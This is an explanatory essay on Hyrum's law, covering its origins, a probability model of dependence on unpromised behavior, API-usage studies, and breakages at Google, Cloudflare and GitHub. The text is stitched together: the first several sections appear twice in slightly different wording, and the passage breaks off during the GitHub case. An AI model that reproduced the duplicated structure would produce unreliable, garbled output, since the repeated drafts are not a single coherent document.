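# Hyrum's law and the downstream consequences of program behavior

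## What does Hyrum's law say, and why does it hold?

Hyrum's law is the observation in software engineering that once a program has enough users, somebody relies on each thing it detectably does, whether or not its makers promised it. Users may rely on the order of a list, the wording of an error message, the time an answer takes, or even a bug. A change can therefore break their work even if the program still does everything its documentation promises. The law is named after Hyrum Wright, a software engineer at Google who ran into the pattern while maintaining code that the rest of the company used. It matters whether a person, a compiler or an AI coding agent changes the software, because every change involves a guess about what other people rely on.

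An *API* (application programming interface, or just interface) is the set of calls, messages or outputs through which other programs or people use a program. The *contract* is what the maintainers promise about that interface, in documentation, types or a standard. The *implementation* is the code that does the work, one of many that would satisfy the same contract. *Observable behavior* is anything a user can detect about the program, and it always goes beyond the contract because no document lists everything. *Unpromised behavior* is the observable behavior that the contract leaves open. A *dependent* is any program, organization or person whose work relies on the program, directly or through others.

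Suppose a company offers a call, `members(group)`, that returns the people in a customer group. The documentation says they can come "in any order", but the code happens to read them from a table where new members are added at the end, so the earliest member always comes first. Developers at another company write a billing script. They try the call on a few groups, see the founder listed first each time, and make the script charge the first person returned. Two years later, the maintainers switch to a faster index that returns the names alphabetically, which the documentation allows. The script still runs and reports no error, but it now charges whoever comes first alphabetically.

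Software researchers call this a *behavioral breaking change*, meaning that the dependent still compiles but runs differently or fails. If the maintainers had deleted `members(group)`, the script's developers would have seen an error as soon as they rebuilt it. *Client–Library Compatibility Testing with API Interaction Snapshots* (2025) notes that tools already detect such syntactic breaks with good accuracy. A behavioral break produces no such error at build time. The same paper gives a real example, a Java method called `getTokenList` that used to return a copy of an internal list. After a seemingly innocuous edit, it returned a fixed-size list still linked to the original, so changing either one changed the other.

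### Where the law came from

Wright spent five years improving Google's core C++ libraries and then moved to tools for changing code across the whole company. He found that even the simplest library change could cause failures in a distant system. He described this in a short web essay, which his colleague Titus Winters (2018) dates to 2014 in *Non-Atomic Refactoring and Software Sustainability*. The essay calls the pattern the "Law of Implicit Interfaces". Alongside the interface that the maintainers document, an *implicit interface* develops, consisting of behavior that the maintainers never promised but users depend on. It grows slowly, mostly without the users' knowledge, and in the extreme case it matches the entire implementation, so that no change is safe.

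In its familiar, blunter wording, the law is that once an API has enough users, the promises in its contract stop mattering, and "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody". Winters named it Hyrum's law and popularized it. In 2024, Wright gave Software Engineering Radio an example of how small a disruptive change can be. His team was reorganizing some of Google's basic file-handling code and edited a comment, which has no effect on what a program does. The edit shifted the line numbers below it, and tests elsewhere began to fail because somebody had copied an exact error message, including its line number, into a test.

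He also said that the observation was not new. Frederick Brooks (1975) gives an earlier example in *The Mythical Man-Month*. When IBM set out to make its System/360 computers run programs written for an older machine, the 1401, its engineers found 30 "curios", results of supposedly invalid operations, that were so widely used that the new machines had to reproduce them. Brooks also notes that some machines leave meaningless data in a register after a multiplication. If the old machine's behavior serves as the definition for a new one, the new one has to reproduce that data, which may rule out a faster way of multiplying.

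The law reached a wide readership through Google's *Software Engineering at Google* (2020), which Wright and Winters co-edited. The book calls the law an axiom and likens it to entropy, because engineers can plan for it and mitigate it but never eradicate it. The comparison is apt as advice on planning, but it overstates the law's certainty. Physicists can say exactly when entropy cannot decrease, whereas nobody can say how many users are "sufficient" for the law to hold.

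Joel Spolsky's older law, from *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (2002), is that "all non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky". It concerns users who run into implementation details they were supposed to be able to ignore, as when a database query runs slowly for reasons that the query language was meant to hide. Hyrum's law is about the effect on maintainers, who can no longer freely change the implementation because users have come to rely on the details it exposes.

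### How a working program comes to rest on an accident

Let *S* be the set of behaviors that the contract allows, *i* the behavior in *S* that the current implementation has, and *W* the set of behaviors under which a dependent program works. The dependent works today if *i* is in *W*, but it is safe against every change that keeps the contract only if all of *S* is in *W*. Running the dependent against the current implementation tests only *i*, so it can pass all its tests and still break when the implementation changes to another behavior in *S*.

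In the billing example, a group of three people has six possible orders, and "in any order" allows all of them. The script charges the right person only in the two orders that put the founder first. A group of ten has 3,628,800 possible orders, and the script is right in one tenth of them. The script's developers have seen only one order for each group, the same one every time, and it put the founder first.

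Contracts of this kind are common and mostly deliberate. Gyori, Lambeth and colleagues call them underdetermined in *NonDex*, because they permit different implementations to return different results for the same input, even if each implementation always returns the same result. This freedom is meant to let implementers choose the fastest method or the one that uses the least memory. But an implementation that always returns the same result misleads people who write code against it into relying on that result. The paper's example is JUnit, a framework for testing Java programs. Many projects had tests that passed only when run in a particular order. Nobody had specified the order, but it stayed the same until the projects moved from Java 6 to Java 7. Many of the tests then failed, even though the specification had not changed.

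A buggy implementation lies outside *S*, and fixing the bug brings it back in. The fix breaks any dependent whose *W* contains the buggy behavior but not the repaired one, even though it makes the implementation follow the contract. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026), a review of the research literature, classifies such breakage under unintended consequences and cites studies of Java and of Python data-science libraries in which maintainers changed a method's behavior only to make it more reasonable.

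Developers rarely notice that their code relies on behavior nobody promised, partly because the code works every time they run it, so nothing prompts them to question the assumption. Documentation helps less than it could. Winters, drawing on experience with hundreds of thousands of code changes, observes that few maintainers spell out what users may expect, and that users then assume that whatever works now will work indefinitely.

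*Detecting Assumptions on Deterministic Implementations of Non-deterministic Specifications* (Shi, Gyori and colleagues, 2016) measured how often code relies on behavior that a specification doesn't guarantee. The researchers found 31 methods in Java's standard library whose specifications leave the result partly open, replaced them with versions that vary the result at random within what the specification allows, and reran existing tests. At least one test failed in 21 of 195 open-source projects (11%) and in 34 of 72 student homework submissions (47%). In total, 60 tests failed in the projects and 110 in the homework. This technique can only expose assumptions about those 31 methods, in code that a test exercises, so the true rates are probably higher.

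The later NonDex work suggests how hard these assumptions are to notice. Gyori and colleagues traced 75 failing tests back to their causes. Each test made between 5 and 9,710 calls whose results the tool had varied, but in 74 of the 75 cases a single call caused the failure. The iteration order of hash tables, which textbooks warn about, accounted for 32 of the failures, while 41 came from a method that lists the fields of a Java class in an order few programmers would think to question. When the researchers automated the search for causes, they discovered that they had got one wrong when searching by hand, so programmers who aren't looking for these assumptions are unlikely to notice them.

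Dependence also passes through intermediaries. Suppose a reporting tool calls `members(group)` and copies the result into a spreadsheet. The report can list members in any order, but a second firm downloads the spreadsheet and charges the person in row one. Its programmers have never seen the documentation for `members(group)` and may not know that the call exists. The Google book describes the same thing happening when a library packs values into a response to a remote request and the recipient comes to depend on their order. Winters points out that a break in a low-level library reaches everything built on top of it, and that the indirect users affected are unlikely to know anything about the library, so even an easy repair becomes hard for them.

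### How many users are enough?

A simple probability model, offered purely as an illustration, shows why numbers matter so much. Suppose each of *n* users relies on some given unpromised behavior with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that one particular user does not rely on it is 1 − *p*, the chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and so the chance that at least one does is

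1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

In the table below, *p* is 1 in 10,000, an invented figure low enough that a maintainer would feel safe ignoring it. The last column is for a program with 1,000 unpromised behaviors, each with that same *p*.

| Users | Chance that somebody relies on one given behavior | Expected number of behaviors, out of 1,000, on which nobody relies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 1% | 990 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 368 |
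| 100,000 | 99.995% | 0.05 |

The turning point is where *n* is about 1/*p*. A maintainer can change nearly anything without hearing a complaint when *n* is well below that, but a given behavior almost certainly has a dependent when *n* is ten times above it. The user's habits are the same in every row. This difference in scale may explain why programmers who have worked on small projects find the law exaggerated, while people who maintain a big company's core libraries find it obvious.

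Independence is the shakier of the two assumptions. Programmers copy from each other, from tutorials and from shared wrappers, so reliance is clustered. Suppose the 10,000 users had all copied one of 100 templates, with a hundred users to each. The mistake would then have only 100 independent chances to arise, and the probability that anybody relied on the behavior would fall from 63% to about 1%. But if anybody did, at least a hundred users would break together. Copying therefore makes breakage rarer but larger, and the expected number of broken users stays at one.

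*p* isn't equal across users or behaviors either, and the two kinds of variation can have opposite effects. If some users are careless and others careful, with the same average *p*, the chance that at least one relies on a given behavior goes up slightly. Differences between behaviors matter more. "Oldest first" is useful, so people will use it, and according to the Google book, usefulness to users is one factor in how hard a behavior is to change. The exact number of microseconds a call takes is useful to almost nobody. If *p* for that behavior is 1 in 10 million, the chance that at least one of 100,000 users depends on it is only 1%.

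### Does "all" mean all?

Taken literally, the law is false. Observable behavior includes endless fine detail, down to the warmth of the processor while the program runs, and the number of users is finite, so some details have no dependents. Direct evidence of how much the law exaggerates is hard to get, because a researcher would have to list the unpromised behavior before counting its uses. Several teams have instead measured how much of the *promised* interface anyone uses, which is easier.

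Harrand, Benelallam and colleagues (2019) investigated Hyrum's law in *API Beauty is in the eye of the Clients* because it seemed to contradict earlier findings that dependents use only a small part of most APIs. They analyzed 2.2 million dependencies on the 94 most popular libraries in Maven Central, the main public repository for Java code. Across all versions of these libraries, including old ones with a handful of users, the median share of types (classes and the like) that no dependent used was 71.8%. In the most popular version of each library, the median was 2.6%, so the number of users explains most of the apparent contradiction.

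It does not disappear entirely. Zaki and Cadar (2025), in *Understanding API Usage and Testing*, searched the code of 3,061 dependents of 21 popular C libraries. Five libraries had no unused function at all, and the other 16 had at least one. A few cases from the two studies, side by side:

| Library | Promised elements | Dependents | Share that no dependent used | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| commons-io 2.4 | 112 types | 21,959 | 0% | Harrand and colleagues |
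| SQLite | 269 functions | 428 | 0% | Zaki and Cadar |
| OpenSSL | 5,282 functions | 444 | 5% | Zaki and Cadar |
| HDF5 | 983 functions | 215 | 61% | Zaki and Cadar |
| hibernate-core 4.3.11 | 2,746 types | 453 | 81.8% | Harrand and colleagues |

SQLite, OpenSSL and hibernate-core have almost the same number of dependents in these samples, but their unused shares range from zero to four fifths. The comparison is rough because one study counts types and the other counts functions, but such a wide gap suggests that the number of dependents only partly explains how much gets used, and that *p* varies greatly between programs. Both studies also leave out private code, and including it would lower the unused shares by an unknown amount.

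Many of the methods and types that dependents use are used by only a few of them. *Towards Supporting Open Source Library Maintainers with Community-Based Analytics* (2025) examined 50 dependents of each library and found that, on average, they used 16% of its public methods. The 50 dependents of Apache HttpComponents Client used 1,308 of its 2,923 methods, and 83% of those 1,308 were used by exactly one dependent. A 51st dependent would therefore very likely use some methods that the first 50 did not. Harrand and colleagues found the same pattern at a larger scale. To move all 6,317 dependents of gson 2.3.1, a Java library for the JSON data format, a rival library would have to support 162 types. Twenty of those types would be enough for 5,669 of the dependents, and the other 142 are needed only by the remaining tenth.

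Reliance on unpromised behavior may be more or less common than these results suggest. It may be more common because every caller of `members(group)` receives the names in some order, whether they want it or not, whereas somebody has to decide to call a function. It may be less common because most callers do nothing with the order. I would not read the 2.6% as either a high or a low estimate for unpromised behavior, but it supports the general claim that use spreads to the less common parts of an interface as the number of users grows.

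## What does Hyrum's law say, and why does it hold?

Hyrum's law is the observation in software engineering that once a program has enough users, somebody will rely on each of its detectable behaviors, whether or not its makers promised it. These behaviors include the order of a list, the wording of an error message, the time an answer takes, and even bugs. A programmer can therefore keep every promise in the documentation and still break the work of people she has never heard of. The law is named after Hyrum Wright, a software engineer at Google, who ran into the pattern while maintaining code that the rest of the company used. It matters whether a person, a compiler or an AI coding agent changes the software, because every change involves a guess about what other people rely on.

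An *API* (application programming interface, or just interface) is the set of calls, messages or outputs through which other programs or people use a program. The *contract* is what the maintainers promise about that interface, in documentation, types or a standard. The *implementation* is the code that does the work, and many different implementations could satisfy the same contract. *Observable behavior* is anything a user can detect about the program. It always goes beyond the contract, because no document lists everything. *Unpromised behavior* is the observable behavior that the contract doesn't specify. A *dependent* is any program, organization or person whose work relies on the program, directly or through others.

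Suppose a company offers a call, `members(group)`, that returns the people in a customer group. The documentation says they can come back in any order, but the code reads them from a table where new members are added at the end, so whoever joined first is always returned first. Programmers at another firm try the call on a few groups while writing a billing script. They see the group's founder at the top each time, so they make the script charge the first person returned. Two years later, the maintainers switch to a faster index that returns names alphabetically. The change is consistent with the documentation, but the script now bills whoever comes first in the alphabet, without reporting an error.

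Software researchers call this a *behavioral breaking change*, in which the dependent program still compiles but runs differently or fails. If maintainers delete a function from a library, programs that call it produce an error as soon as they are rebuilt. *Client–Library Compatibility Testing with API Interaction Snapshots* (2025) notes that tools already detect such syntactic breaks with good accuracy. Behavioral breaks often give no such signal. The same paper describes a real example, a Java method called `getTokenList` that used to return a copy of an internal list. After a seemingly innocuous edit, it returned a fixed-size list that shared its storage with the original, so changing either one altered the other.

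### Where the law came from

Wright spent five years improving Google's core C++ libraries and then moved to working on tools for changing code on a large scale. He found that even the simplest library change could cause failures in some distant system, and he described this in a short web essay. In *Non-Atomic Refactoring and Software Sustainability*, his colleague Titus Winters (2018) dates the essay to 2014. The essay also calls the pattern the "Law of Implicit Interfaces". Besides the interface that the maintainers document, a library develops an *implicit interface*, which consists of the unpromised behavior that users depend on. It grows slowly, mostly without the users' knowledge. In the extreme case, it coincides with the implementation, so no change is safe.

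In its familiar wording, the law says that given enough users of an API, the promises in the contract stop mattering, and "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody". Winters named it Hyrum's law and popularized it. Wright told Software Engineering Radio in 2024 that his team had caused tests elsewhere to fail by editing a comment, a line that has no effect on what a program does, while reorganizing some of Google's basic file-handling code. The edit shifted the line numbers below it, and somebody had pasted an error message into a test word for word, including the line number.

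He also said, correctly, that the observation was not new. Frederick Brooks (1975), in *The Mythical Man-Month*, describes what happened when IBM made its System/360 computers imitate an older machine, the 1401. The engineers found 30 "curios", results of supposedly invalid operations, that were so widely used that they had to be considered part of the machine's definition. Brooks also gives the example of machines that leave meaningless data in a register after a multiplication. If the old machine serves as the definition, this data becomes part of it, and reproducing it may rule out a faster way of multiplying.

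The law reached a wider readership through *Software Engineering at Google* (2020), which Wright and Winters co-edited. The book calls the law an axiom and compares it to entropy, in that engineers can plan for it and mitigate it but never eradicate it. The comparison is useful for planning, but it overstates the law's certainty, because physicists can say exactly when entropy cannot decrease, whereas nobody can say how many users are "sufficient".

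In *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (2002), Joel Spolsky wrote that "all non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky", so users have to learn about the underlying implementation when it causes them problems. The newer Hyrum's law describes how maintainers lose the freedom to change that implementation because users have come to rely on the details they can observe.

### How a working program comes to rest on an accident

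Let *S* be the set of behaviors that the contract allows, *i* the behavior in *S* that the current implementation has, and *W* the set of behaviors under which the dependent program works. The program works today if *i* is in *W*, but it is safe against every change that keeps the contract only if all of *S* is in *W*. Tests against the current implementation check only *i*, so the program can pass all of them and still break when the implementation changes to a behavior that is in *S* but not in *W*.

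In the billing example, "in any order" allows all six possible orders of a three-person group. The script charges the right person only in the two that put the founder first. A ten-person group has 3,628,800 allowed orders, and the script charges the right person in a tenth of them. The script's authors have seen each group in only one order, with the founder first.

Maintainers often leave such slack on purpose. In *NonDex*, Gyori, Lambeth and colleagues call such contracts underdetermined because they permit different implementations to return different results for the same input, even if each implementation always returns the same result. This lets implementers choose the fastest method, for instance. But an implementation that always behaves the same way misleads people who write code against it. The paper gives the example of JUnit, a framework for testing Java programs. Many projects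 had tests that passed only in a particular order. No specification fixed that order, but it held steady until the projects moved from Java 6 to Java 7, when many of the tests failed even though the specification had not changed.

A buggy implementation lies outside *S*, and fixing the bug brings it back in. The fix still breaks any dependent whose *W* contains the buggy behavior but not the repaired behavior, even though the maintainers are now honoring their contract. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026), a review of the research literature, classifies such breakage as an unintended consequence and cites studies of Java and of Python data-science libraries in which maintainers changed a method's behavior only to make it more reasonable.

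Programmers whose code depends on another program rarely notice what they are assuming about its behavior, partly because the assumptions hold on every run and nothing draws attention to them. Documentation helps less than it could. Winters, who has been involved in hundreds of thousands of code changes, observes that few maintainers state what users may expect, and that users then assume whatever works now will work indefinitely.

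Shi, Gyori and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting Assumptions on Deterministic Implementations of Non-deterministic Specifications*, measured how often code assumes more than a specification guarantees. They found 31 methods in Java's standard library whose specifications leave the result partly open, built versions that vary the result within what the specification allows, and ran programs' tests against them. This exposed 60 unreliable tests in 21 of 195 open-source projects (11%) and 110 in 34 of 72 student homework submissions (47%). The technique can only reveal assumptions about those 31 methods, in code that the tests run, so the true rates are probably higher.

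The NonDex work suggests how hard these assumptions are to find. Gyori and colleagues traced 75 failing tests to their causes. The tool had varied the results of between 5 and 9,710 calls in each failing test, but in 74 of the 75 cases exactly one call caused the failure. The iteration order of hash tables, a well-known trap, accounted for 32 failures, while a method that lists the fields of a Java class accounted for 41. When the researchers automated the search for causes, they found that they had got one wrong in their earlier search by hand. Programmers who aren't looking for such an assumption are unlikely to notice it.

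A program can also come to depend on another program's behavior through an intermediary. For example, a reporting tool might call `members(group)` and copy the result into a spreadsheet, row by row. The report works with the rows in any order, but a second firm downloads the spreadsheet and charges the person in row one. That firm's programmers have never seen the documentation of `members(group)` and may not know that the call exists. The Google book describes the same thing happening when a library packs values into a response to a remote request and the recipient comes to depend on their order. Winters points out that a break in a low-level library also reaches indirect users, who are unlikely to know anything about the library, even if the repair might be easy for someone who did.

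### How many users are enough?

A simple probability model, purely an illustration, shows why numbers matter so much. Suppose each of *n* users relies on some given unpromised behavior with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that one particular user does not rely on it is 1 − *p*, the chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and so the chance that at least one does is

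1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

In this example, *p* is 1 in 10,000, an invented figure low enough that a maintainer might feel safe ignoring it. The last column below shows the result if the program has 1,000 unpromised behaviors, each with that same *p*.

| Users | Chance that somebody relies on one given behavior | Expected number of behaviors, out of 1,000, on which nobody relies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 1% | 990 |
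| 10,000 | 63% | 368 |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 0.05 |

The turning point is where *n* is about 1/*p*. Well below it, a maintainer can change nearly anything without complaints, but at ten times that number, someone almost certainly depends on any given behavior. The users' habits are the same in every row. This may explain why the law can seem exaggerated to people working on a small project and obvious to those who maintain a big company's core libraries.

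The model's less plausible assumption is that users come to rely on the behavior independently. Programmers copy from each other, from tutorials and from shared code, so groups of them often rely on the same behavior. Suppose the 10,000 users had all copied one of 100 templates, with a hundred users to each. The mistake could then arise independently only 100 times, and the probability that anybody relied on the behavior would fall from 63% to about 1%. If anybody did rely on it, though, at least a hundred users would break together. Copying therefore makes breakage rarer but larger, and the expected number of broken users is still one.

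The assumption that *p* is equal across users and behaviors is also wrong. If some users are careless and others careful, with the same average *p*, the chance that at least one relies on a given behavior goes up slightly. Differences between behaviors matter more. "Oldest first" is useful, so people will use it, and according to the Google book, the difficulty of a change depends in part on how useful users find the behavior. The exact number of microseconds a call takes is useful to almost nobody. If its *p* is 1 in 10 million, there is only a 1% chance that any of 100,000 users relies on it.

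### Does "all" mean all?

Taken literally, the law is false. Observable behavior includes endless details, down to the processor's temperature while the program runs, but the number of users is finite, so some details have no dependents. It is harder to say how much the law exaggerates, because counting the uses of unpromised behavior would require listing that behavior first. Several teams have instead measured how much of the *promised* interface anyone uses, which is easier.

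Harrand, Benelallam and colleagues (2019), in *API Beauty is in the eye of the Clients*, examined an apparent contradiction between the law and earlier findings that dependents use only a small part of most APIs. They analyzed 2.2 million dependencies on the 94 most popular libraries in Maven Central, a large public repository of Java code. Differences in the number of users explain most of the contradiction. The median share of types (classes and the like) that no dependent used was 71.8% across all versions of these libraries, including those with a handful of users, but only 2.6% in the most popular version of each library.

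Some of it remains. Zaki and Cadar (2025), in *Understanding API Usage and Testing*, searched the code of 3,061 dependents of 21 popular C libraries. Five libraries had no unused function at all, and the other 16 had at least one. Here are a few cases from the two studies:

| Library | Promised elements | Dependents | Share that no dependent used | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| commons-io 2.4 | 112 types | 21,959 | 0% | Harrand and colleagues |
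| SQLite | 269 functions | 428 | 0% | Zaki and Cadar |
| OpenSSL | 5,282 functions | 444 | 5% | Zaki and Cadar |
| HDF5 | 983 functions | 215 | 61% | Zaki and Cadar |
| hibernate-core 4.3.11 | 2,746 types | 453 | 81.8% | Harrand and colleagues |

SQLite, OpenSSL and hibernate-core have almost the same number of dependents in these samples, but the unused share ranges from zero to four fifths. The comparison is rough because one study counts types and the other counts functions. Still, a gap that wide suggests that the number of dependents only partly explains how much goes unused, and that *p* varies enormously between programs. Both studies also omit private code, and counting it could only lower the unused shares.

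Much of the API that dependents do use is used by only a few of them. *Towards Supporting Open Source Library Maintainers with Community-Based Analytics* (2025) covers 50 dependents of each library, which on average used 16% of its public methods. For Apache HttpComponents Client, the 50 used about 1,308 of 2,923 methods, and 83% of those had exactly one user, so a fifty-first dependent would very likely use some methods that the others didn't. Harrand and colleagues found a similar pattern at a larger scale. Moving all 6,317 dependents of gson 2.3.1, a Java library for the JSON data format, to a rival library would mean providing for 162 types. Twenty types would be enough for 5,669 of the dependents, and the other 142 would be needed only for the remaining tenth.

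It is unclear how far these results apply to unpromised behavior. Somebody has to decide to call a function, whereas every caller of `members(group)` receives the names in some order, though most may do nothing with it. The 2.6% supports the general claim that as users multiply, they use more of an interface's less popular parts, but it is not an estimate for unpromised behavior.

"All" could also be read as describing a limit. In the model, if the list of behaviors is fixed and each has a *p* above zero, every behavior acquires a dependent as *n* grows without end. Real programs never reach that limit, because they have finitely many users and each release adds behavior. The most defensible version is Winters's own, that at scale "basically everything has the potential to be a breaking change for someone". The word "potential" makes the law a rule of thumb about what maintainers can know.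 Many unpromised behaviors are in fact safe to change, but maintainers can't tell from the contract which ones.

### Whose fault is the breakage?

Many programmers object that this view is too kind to users. The documentation of `members(group)` reads "in any order", so people who relied on a particular order accepted the risk that it would change. They argue that a contract exists to settle in advance who bears that risk. If maintainers had to preserve every behavior anyone relied on, careful users would have to put up with slower code and bugs that nobody dares to fix for the sake of careless ones, and there would be little point in writing a contract.

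The Google book partly accepts this argument, but says that even with good intentions, excellent engineers and solid code review, "we cannot assume perfect adherence to published contracts or best practices". Clear promises do give maintainers some freedom. But somebody has to find, understand and repair each breakage, and the maintainers should count that work when they decide whether a change is worth making. Wright similarly calls the pasted line number bad practice, but notes that the tests failed anyway. Blame determines who should be responsible for a repair, but Hyrum's law only predicts that repairs will be needed.

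The book considers some reliance on unpromised behavior acceptable. It is fine in a script that will run once this afternoon, but a liability in a program that has to last ten years, because in that time somebody will probably find a good reason to change what the program depends on. Winters says that users who want their code to last should find out which uses the maintainers allow, and that maintainers should state those uses clearly and do most of the work when an update requires changes to other people's code.

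Google assigns fault differently inside the company. Under what the Google book calls the Beyoncé Rule, if a change to shared infrastructure causes an outage in a product, and no test in the company's common automated testing system had caught the problem, the infrastructure change is not at fault. The slogan is "If you liked it, you should have put a CI test on it", CI being continuous integration, the practice of running tests automatically as code changes. The rule applies regardless of the contract, so a team that relies on a documented promise but never tested it can't blame the infrastructure team. With a test, a team at least gets a warning before the change goes out, even if it relies on an unpromised order.

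The rule suits a company where maintainers can run nearly everyone's tests, but it does not work for outside users. The objection from malpractice is also weaker for indirect users. The programmers who wrote the billing script had one short phrase to read and ignored it, so it is fair to hold them responsible. The firm that charges whoever is in row one of a spreadsheet never saw that phrase. And however thoroughly either firm tested its own code, the maintainers of `members(group)` could not run those tests, and would first learn of the dependence from a complaint.

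## What has happened when programs changed within their contracts?

The billing script is a made-up example, but changes by Google, Cloudflare, GitHub and OpenAI have broken other people's work in much the same way. Each company had a sensible reason for its change, and none had clearly promised to keep the old behavior.

### Google changes how C++ sorts

`std::sort` is the standard way to put a list in order in C++, the language of much of Google's infrastructure. A programmer gives it a list and, optionally, a rule for comparing two elements. The C++ standard requires the result to follow that rule, but elements that the rule treats as equal can come out in any order.

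A sort that compares only the first number in each pair can put {1,1} and {1,2} in either order, because their first numbers are equal. Both results are correct. A program that assumes {1,1} will come first may work for years with one sorting method and fail with the next. Databases can also return tied rows in any order. *Changing std::sort at Google’s Scale and Beyond* (Kutenin, 2022) gives a seven-row table that the databases PostgreSQL and MySQL return in different orders for the same query, because the query sorts by a column with many ties.

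Kutenin and his colleagues at Google wanted a faster sort. The existing method made many comparisons whose results a processor can't predict, and each wrong guess slows the sort. The replacement avoids most of that guessing and runs about 20–30% faster on random data. It also moves elements differently, so equal elements can end up in a different order.

The team shuffled each list just before sorting it and ran all of Google's tests dozens of times to find code that relied on the old order. A couple of thousand tests depended on how the sorting and selection routines happened to arrange elements, and fixing them took about a year.

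Much of the difficulty came from golden tests, which compare a program's entire output with a saved copy. When one fails, engineers know that the output has changed, but not whether the change matters to anyone. Kutenin's team found that this made the repairs almost impossible to automate. They could narrow the search by replacing individual calls to `std::sort` with `std::stable_sort`, which keeps ties in their original order. If the test then passed, they had probably found the call responsible. Some teams kept the stable version, although it was 10–15% slower and needed extra memory. Others realized that something else was wrong and asked for a different fix.

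Some of the failures exposed real mistakes. `std::nth_element` puts the correct element in one chosen position and leaves the others only roughly arranged. Programmers had called it for one position, called it again for another, and then read both, even though the second call can move the element that the first had put in place. The year of work produced a faster sort and uncovered several hundred bugs, some of them critical.

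A failing test is also much less harmful than a failure in a running system. Kutenin describes what could go wrong there, though he doesn't report that it did. While a new version is reaching machines one by one, two machines could return different results for the same data. A compression program that uses `std::sort` internally could also produce slightly different files under the new version. Another service, still running the old version, might compare *checksums*, short values computed from a file's bytes to detect changes. The checksums wouldn't match, which could cause errors or even lost data. In a couple of places, the team put the old sorting code back to give the people who depended on it time to migrate.

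### Cloudflare reverses two records

The domain name system (DNS) translates names into the numeric addresses that computers use to reach each other. Most devices use a resolver, a server that looks up the name and sends back an answer. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a popular public resolver called 1.1.1.1. Suppose `shop.example` is an alias for `cdn.example`, whose address is 192.0.2.1. A program that asks for the address of `shop.example` gets back an alias (CNAME) record and an address (A) record.

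The resolver stores recent records, each with its own expiry time. If the address has expired but the alias is still valid, the resolver looks up only the address and combines the two. As Neuteboom (2026) explains in *What came first*, the code that combined them used to put the aliases in a new list and then add the addresses. On December 2, 2025, Cloudflare changed the code to save memory. The new code added the aliases to the end of the existing list of addresses, so in some answers the alias came last.

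Most DNS software can read such an answer. One common Linux program, systemd-resolved, collects all the records before it searches them, so their order makes no difference. But many Linux programs use `getaddrinfo`, a function in the standard C library, glibc. It reads the records once, from top to bottom, and keeps track of the name whose address it currently needs:

| Step | Alias first | Address first |
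|---|---|---|
| Start | Needs `shop.example` | Needs `shop.example` |
| Record 1 | Alias: now needs `cdn.example` | Address of `cdn.example`: wrong name, so skips it |
| Record 2 | Address of `cdn.example`: keeps it | Alias: now needs `cdn.example` |
| End | Returns 192.0.2.1 | No records left, so finds no address |

The answer on the right contains everything the program needs, but the function skips the address before it reaches the alias.

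Some Cisco network switches reacted much worse, restarting repeatedly, which could cut off an office's network each time. In a notice published on the day of the incident, Cisco (2026) listed several lines of small-business switches that restarted after a fatal error in their DNS software. According to iTnews' *Cloudflare DNS reply change crashed Cisco SME switches*, switches around the world rebooted every 10 to 30 minutes, apparently after looking up names such as those of their time servers. Administrators found they could stop the reboots by turning off either DNS or clock synchronization.

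Cloudflare put the change in its testing environment on December 10, 2025, and began the global release at 23:48 UTC on January 7, 2026. The release had reached 90% of servers by 17:40 the next day. Cloudflare declared an incident at 18:19, started reversing the release eight minutes later, and finished at 19:55. Its tests had missed the problem because none checked the order of the records.

Whether the change was within the contract is debatable. The relevant standard, RFC 1034 from 1987, describes an answer as "possibly preface by one or more CNAME RRs" (resource records), which sounds like aliases come first. But the sentence has none of the formal keywords, such as MUST, that mark requirements in later standards, because those keywords were only standardized ten years later. RFC 1034 does state that order is insignificant within a set of records sharing a name and type, but an alias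 and an address belong to different sets, and the standard has no explicit rule for ordering the sets. Neuteboom reads it as leaving the order open. Cloudflare's original programmers had put the aliases first, but nobody wrote a test to keep them there because the wording was so ambiguous.

The danger had come up before, when Abley (2015), in *Ordering of RRSets in DNS Messages*, proposed clarifying the standard to match what deployed software already did. In the discussion, Ray Bellis argued that the standard should instead say that clients must not depend on the order. Vixie (2015), in *draft-jabley-dnsop-ordered-answers*, replied that more than a billion installed clients would fail to read an answer in which the alias came after the record it pointed to, but Abley's proposal expired.

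Within a week of the incident, Abley, by then at Cloudflare, revived it with Neuteboom. *Ordering of RRSets in DNS Message Sections* (Abley and Neuteboom, 2026) would require servers to treat the answer as an ordered list and would let clients reject answers built differently. Engineers on the mailing list objected that this was too broad. They preferred a rule that servers *should* send aliases in order and clients *must* accept any order, which would tolerate the old software without excusing new software that repeats its mistake. Another version, issued in August 2026, left the requirements unchanged and was still waiting for time on the working group's agenda. Cloudflare went back to the old order without waiting for a ruling and has no plans to change it again.

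I would put glibc and the Cisco switches in different categories. Dave Lawrence, an engineer quoted in *Cloudflare CNAME ordering issue?* (Abley, 2026), made a similar distinction at the time, doubting that "expectations" was the right word for a device that crashed on receiving an answer. The standard's text gives some support to software that reads "preface" as a rule, but nothing in it makes it acceptable for a switch to restart. The distinction made little practical difference to Cloudflare, since reversing the change was the quickest way to help both groups.

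### GitHub compresses the same files differently

GitHub, the largest site for hosting source code, offers a download link for every tagged version of a project. Storing all those archives permanently would take too much space, so GitHub generates them on request with Git, the version-control program the site is built on, and keeps them for a limited time.

Many build systems download these archives automatically. To guard against tampering, they record an archive's checksum once, check every later download against it, and stop the build if the checksums differ. But a checksum depends on the exact bytes of the compressed file, and the same contents can be compressed in many valid ways.

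*archive-tar* (Scharfe, June 2022) proposed that Git compress archives with its own code so that it would no longer need gzip, a separate program. Git 2.38 included the change. GitHub installed that version on January 30, 2023, and the checksums of its generated archives changed, even though the files inside were identical. Builds failed for many users of Bazel, a build tool from Google, and other package systems had the same problem.

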